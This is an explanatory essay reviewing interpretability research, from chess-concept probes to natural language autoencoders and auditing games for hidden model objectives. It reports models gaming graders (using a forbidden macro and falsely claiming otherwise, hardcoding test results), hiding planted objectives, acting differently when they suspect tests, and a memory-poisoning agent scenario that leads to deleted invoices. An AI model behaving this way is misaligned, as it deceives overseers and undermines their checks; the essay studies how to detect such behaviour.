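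Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less overlap with human concepts in the later layers of another program. The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They trained probes to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, in its activations. In the early layers, the best kind of probe was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent. They conclude that the model's representations become "alien" in later layers.

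That conclusion is too strong. A low score shows that the probes didn't find the human concept, but it doesn't show what the layer represents instead. By layer 15 the network has nearly chosen its move, and it may have discarded facts about the position that it no longer needs. High scores in early layers aren't very informative either, because those layers are close to the raw position, which is more or less enough to work out who controls the centre.

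A second result suggests that the model's concepts may be narrower than people's. Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The probes' accuracy on knight outposts, advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The model also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so it may have learnt patterns tied to the usual starting position. A person can easily understand a concept like "outpost, but only in familiar positions", though they might not think to look for it.

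### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn machine concepts that they lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and using a network to evaluate them. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position and compared it with weaker ones it had explored. They then looked for a direction v in activation space, involving as few neurons as possible, such that

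v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those in a weaker one. A direction that fits suggests that AlphaZero plays for something that the direction measures. The researchers then collected other positions where the same direction fitted AlphaZero's choice, to use as examples of the concept.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, the student learnt much more from the examples than from random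 positions from AlphaZero's games.

Next they checked whether each concept was new by trying to rebuild it from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions found in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Because this test compares games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could pass as new.

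Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
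| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, because the pawn has advanced. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still come out better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

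Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learnt to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test this, but the researchers used such a control only for the student network. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the reported standard error suggests.

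The study also can't show what share of machine concepts people could learn, because the researchers removed nearly all the candidates before any person saw them. It doesn't show that people couldn't grasp the rejected ones either, since the first filter tested whether a network could learn them.

The grandmasters learnt the concepts from examples, without an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues find the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and say it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The study supports the claim that people can learn machine concepts, but it doesn't give anyone a picturable explanation of AlphaZero. A grandmaster may now play the right move without being able to say why, much like the driver choosing a parking space.

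### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts, partly because familiar words encourage people to see familiar concepts in a model. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would use the word sentiment_M (M for machine) for what the neuron responds to, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

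A useful word also needs the right level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" is too vague to convey much. And people can combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they can't do with a paragraph of description.

To test this, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word and left the model's weights unchanged. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. A third stood for responses that the model itself rates as good, and using it in prompts gave the researchers some idea of what the model rates highly.

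Only the third word helps people learn a machine concept, since the other two teach the model human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They think new words work best for concepts just beyond what people already understand, which people can learn with some help.

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that existing words are enough. They agree that people may be able to describe any concept in ordinary language, although the description could be long and cumbersome. This position is close to Explanatory Optimism and much weaker than the claim in their paper's title.

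They are more pessimistic about the gap closing by itself as models get bigger, and expect it to widen as models overtake people. They also point out that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why. Such cases may be better candidates for alien concepts than anything in chess, because AlphaZero's moves at least have a purpose that people share.

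### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of a language model's internal representations are closely tied to words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), it measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activations tends to make the word "France" more likely later, the model is ready to express that concept, even if it never does so in the text at hand.

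Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction of the method on an open model.

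Once "France" is active in the J-space, Anthropic's model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more demanding abilities.

This suggests that the model's more deliberate reasoning depends on concepts that have names, which is encouraging for people who want explanations they can follow. But most of the model's processing takes place outside the J-space, and the lens can't show whether that processing uses concepts people can't grasp. Researchers might still explain how a model handles grammar even though the model can't report it, just as physiologists can explain how people keep their balance even though people can't describe it themselves. Even within the J-space, the concept a word stands for in the model may differ from what people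 mean by the word, as with sentiment_M.

### How to test the conjecture

No failure to understand a concept can refute the strong version of Explanatory Optimism, because somebody might understand it later. Researchers also cannot expect to prove that a concept has no short description, since no program can compute the length of the shortest description in every case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable, yet they base the field on this unfalsifiable conjecture.

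Researchers could test the weak version once they specify how much "most" is and how much help people may have. They could list the parts of a model that affect its outputs most and choose some at random, since researchers tend to publish the parts they managed to explain. They could then give trained people a month and any tools they like, and ask them to predict the effects of edits to those parts that nobody has tried. If people succeeded with nine parts in ten, and kept doing so as models became more capable, that would be good evidence for the weak version. A success rate that fell with each new model would count against it, especially if more time and better tools didn't help.

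Researchers could also extend the chess study by looking for concepts that networks repeatedly learn from examples and apply to new cases, but that experts still can't use after long training with explanations and memory aids. Such a concept would be useful, and networks could learn it, but people probably couldn't. Researchers could start with the two concepts on which the grandmasters got worse, although four puzzles before and four after are far too few to tell whether people can learn them.

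## Which kind of explanation helps people inspect AI systems?

People inspect AI models for different reasons. Suppose a company is about to let a language model manage its customers' accounts. It wants to flag requests from fraudsters, which requires detecting a property it can already define. It also wants to find any faults nobody has thought of, which requires discovering unknown properties. If the model refuses a customer's request for no obvious reason, the company will want to know whether the model would have refused the same request in different words, which requires predicting behaviour on new inputs. Finally, it wants to be sure that the model never reveals a password, which requires ruling a behaviour out.

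What an explanation needs to provide depends on the task. A detector only has to separate two kinds of case reliably, and nobody needs to know why it works. Someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't know what to test for, so they need an explanation they can read and notice something odd in. The explanation can contain mistakes as long as they have time to check it. To predict what would happen if the prompt changed, people need to know what caused the behaviour, and a list of everything the model was representing at the time isn't enough. An explanation used to rule out a behaviour has to cover every part of the model that might produce it.

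### Detecting harmful requests

A simple probe is hard to outperform at detecting a property that people can already label. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of two kinds of detector for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. A linear probe multiplies each activation at some layer by a weight and adds up the results, and the researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. A sparse detector does the same with only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected sparse detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

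The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak added, meaning text intended to get past a model's safeguards. Others were harmful-looking requests made harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, which came from other collections and used other jailbreaks. Each detector's score is how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

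The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder did help the team notice a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before comparing the detectors, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect accidental patterns about as well. After these and similar results from other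 groups, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't really test sparse autoencoders. In his view, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not produce a better detector, since a rule that uses few concepts doesn't have to generalise better than one that uses many. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model's own concept might be "schmarmful", a category that nearly always matches what is labelled harmful. An autoencoder that captured this concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels, although people would learn more about the model from it.

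Both points are fair, but they don't explain the whole gap. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the autoencoder's rewritten activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the rewriting had lost relevant information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

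A major weakness of probes is that they need labelled examples. Marks thinks that much of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people can't get them. For example, one model might give the answer it believes and another the answer it thinks the user believes, and it may be hard to collect data that separates the two. People who could identify the relevant features inside the model wouldn't need such data. But Marks also reports that simply deleting words worked well on the task he had used to illustrate this idea, which made the task weaker evidence for it.

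Even an accurate detector needs a second check when what it detects is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Someone then has to decide which alarms to act on, and the probe's weights won't help them decide.

### Searching for planted flaws

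People can only train a probe to detect a fault they have already thought of. To study how to find unknown faults, researchers use auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Marks, who led that work, later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also been a good way to find the objective, so the game was weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it first seemed.

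People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

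With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They used another AI system to write many varied prompts. The best tool had the target model continue raw text, and it raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation. One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated people from different companies.

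Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession. On one model, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders, 1 of 16 with chat alone, and 15 of 16 with the best prompting tools.

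The investigator also failed to use good clues. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Even a clear and relevant explanation may not help a reader who doesn't see what to test next. A better investigator might have done more with the same features, so these results depend on Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as the tools.

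### Explanations written by models

Another way to make activations readable is to train language models to describe them. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as what language the other model's input text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training the oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

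Asking questions can be unreliable because a language model can guess a plausible answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 per cent. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, without detecting anything the model did with the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

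A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector, the full list of activations at one layer for one token, and writes a few paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and it also improves the reconstructor. The score is

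1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation vector)

so always giving the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle invent a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

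Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits before releasing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, references to Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers in the original language.

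In another audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a stored set of commands) despite instructions not to, then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead the task's grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions similar hidden reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

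NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests more often than they admit. Researchers read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description showed awareness of a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 showed such awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. They warn against reading the percentages literally, since they would change if someone looked at more or fewer tokens. (In one blackmail test, the NLA found awareness *less* often than the model stated it openly.)

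These findings helped auditors work out why a model had misbehaved, or how far to trust a test. That is useful before a release but not nearly enough to certify that a model is safe. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that the system cards published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability mostly on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Most of the examples in the cards are hedged for that reason.

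An auditing game gives a rough idea of how much NLAs help. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on false documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI models, then taught it to exploit most of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws. Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent with other tools. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer included particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

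At that success rate, people learn very little from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden aim, and an audit would discover that aim 15 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still 8.6 per cent. Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent, but attempts with the same tool on the same layer will often fail for the same reason.

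### How much of the text is true

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. For example, one described a text about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle, which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the original texts and found what they call a substantial rate of false claims, which more training did little to change. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important in another way.

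Readers can check an NLA's claims about the text by looking at the text, but they can't do this for claims that the model suspects it is being tested. Claims of this second kind make NLAs interesting, but we don't know whether they are wrong more or less often than claims about Korean chronicles.

The reconstruction score doesn't solve the problem, because a false detail may hardly affect it. Suppose the subject of a text determines 70 per cent of the variation in activations and the name of a king determines 0.01 per cent. A description that gets only the king wrong will score almost as well as one that gets both right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 40 conversations. When a monitor model compared the true account of an activation vector with accounts of other vectors, it favoured the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives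 were fluent accounts of the same vector with one to four claims made false, it favoured the true account only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a weak signal of the same kind. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not reliably enough to judge a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes the group's warning that the training doesn't enforce faithfulness, but points out that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also objects to reconstruction as the criterion for a good explanation.

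Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on questions with known answers, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They asked it to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every way of phrasing the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. So the descriptions contained something that Qwen had represented but couldn't readily report. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the document alone, so a stronger model can get the same information without any NLA.)

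Another of their tests gave less encouraging results. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake, and checked whether the NLA's description revealed this. Better NLAs did not perform better on this test. On two other tests, one about the period of a book and one about methods for solving mathematical problems, performance got worse with long training even while the reconstruction score was still improving.

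Researchers have found ways to reduce the false claims. Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The judge can only correct claims that someone can check, and accuracy about the text may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead reward a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations it could fit. This slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models.

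NLAs are a difficult case for both sides of the dispute over pictures and proofs. Anyone can follow a paragraph of English, but a fluent mistake can still mislead them. A computer can calculate the reconstruction score by rule, as people who prefer symbolic explanations would like, but the score measures reconstruction rather than whether the explanation is correct.

### Predicting the effect of a change

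Attribution graphs are meant to identify causes more directly, by estimating how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output and showing which features influenced which others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check an NLA's account of a strange answer. A user had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 came from that earlier calculation and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool.

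That graph is a picturable explanation of one answer, based on causal evidence. But it has the same faults as the autoencoder, since a feature missing from the dictionary can't appear in the graph. The full graphs are also so large that researchers have to prune them. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher praised recent work on such graphs because it recognizes that people may need to adjust the features by hand and no longer assumes that the features are the model's true units. A graph of one output also doesn't show what the model would do with a tool that returned 600.

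Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for reading activations help anyone answer questions like that. They first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, a user had asked the model Gemma 3 to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma's answer was between 2 and 9. The names max and min apparently caused this mistake, since it occurred in only one of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them a and b.

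The researchers selected edits from thousands of such experiments. Some had changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and the others had changed it by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would have a large effect. Sometimes it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main test. They also didn't help when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, or when another AI system spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

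The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same tools do better in auditing games, where a planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as talk of biased graders in the middle of a recipe. With an ordinary mistake, everything the tool reports is already in the conversation, and the reader has to guess which part mattered.

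This is strong evidence against these tools for prediction, partly because several people who worked on it also helped to develop NLAs. But its scope is limited. The predictor could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. This ruled out activation patching, for example. The test also used only behaviours that people can explain by editing a prompt, which may exclude cases where a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

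Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the four case studies in the NLA paper, including the answers in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This suggests that auditors should ask a capable model for its guesses before they use an NLA. The NLA may still have been useful, because one of several guesses becomes more credible when the audited model's activations support it.

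For now, editing the prompt is the best way to find out what a change would do. A full investigation of one behaviour costs a dollar or two and produces a short explanation in plain English, for example that names suggesting a range cause the error. Anyone with access to the model can test this explanation, but it isn't mechanistic because it doesn't describe the model's internal steps.

### Ruling a behaviour out

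Ordinary testing can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each test, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after three million tests without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. This only works if the tests resemble real use in the ways that affect the model's behaviour. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, three million passes are little evidence of what it will do with customers.

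The NLA results are therefore a reason not to rule out misbehaviour on the basis of Claude Opus 4.6's test results alone, though they don't show how the model would act when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Interpretability can weaken a claim of safety in this way even when it falls far short of establishing one. To establish safety, researchers would have to show that the explanation covers everything in the model that could cause misbehaviour, and an NLA that describes one layer at 50 tokens covers far less than that.

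A proof could cover everything, but only for small models so far. Compact proofs have guaranteed the accuracy of one-layer transformers, and ARC's estimates of rare events work best on networks with random weights. The errors a proof must allow for accumulate as networks get deeper. For large models, it is also hard to state what to prove. For example, defining "the model never reveals the password" as "no reply contains the password" would miss a model that spells it backwards, gives one letter in each of eight replies, or hides it in the first letters of a poem. Each case added to the definition makes the proof harder, and nobody can be sure that every case has been included.

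Engineers can rule out some behaviours more easily by proving something about the software around the model than by understanding the model itself. If the model never receives the password, and a short program compares passwords without passing them on, the company's engineers only have to check that program to rule out a leak. This doesn't work for a behaviour like giving customers subtly bad advice, because the model has to give advice to do its job.

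### Models with tools, memory and other agents

The password example also shows that the danger may lie partly outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself. But companies increasingly use models as agents, which can search the web, run programs, keep notes and message other agents, so much of what matters happens outside any one network.

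Suppose one agent reads a web page that falsely says the finance department has approved the deletion of last year's invoices, and saves this in a shared notes file. A week later, another agent reads the note and deletes the invoices. A perfect explanation of each agent would show that the first summarised the page correctly and that the second believed it had permission and followed a sensible rule. To explain why the invoices are gone, someone also has to read the logs and find out why one agent could save unconfirmed claims as facts and another could delete files without asking anybody.

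A formal guarantee has the same gap. It may cover a network's behavior on every input of a certain kind, but a tool, a saved note or another agent can supply an input of a different kind. Separate guarantees for two agents also don't guarantee that the agents will behave well together, unless the inputs each guarantee covers always include the other agent's messages.

Agents also produce far more text than current tools can explain. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand. Bazzani and Mossing tried giving the NLA the average of many neighbouring activations instead. This made it easier to notice when Qwen had invented a result after a tool failed, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to discover,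 because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

### A standard for each task

On present evidence, a company that inspects its model could reasonably use a different standard for each of the four tasks.

| Task | What works best so far | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | A linear probe, even if nobody can interpret its weights | Mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and false alarms in real use |
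| Finding an unknown property | Many varied prompts, together with explanations people can read | Whether a separate method confirms the finding |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | A claim about causes, tested by editing prompts | Whether it predicts better than someone who has only read the conversation |
| Ruling a behaviour out | A proof, for small networks or for simple software around the model | Whether the formal statement covers every form of the behaviour |

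The case for readable explanations is strongest when people are searching for unknown faults, because a mistaken hint wastes only the time it takes to check. These explanations are least suitable for showing that a model lacks a behaviour, since a reader can't see what an explanation has omitted. Symbolic explanations would suit that task much better, but nobody has produced one for a large model.

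Researchers can also use the methods in sequence. If an NLA's output suggests that a model is trying to mislead its grader, they can edit the prompts to find out what triggers this behaviour. They can then use the edited prompts as labelled examples to train a low-compute probe that checks every conversation for the same behaviour.
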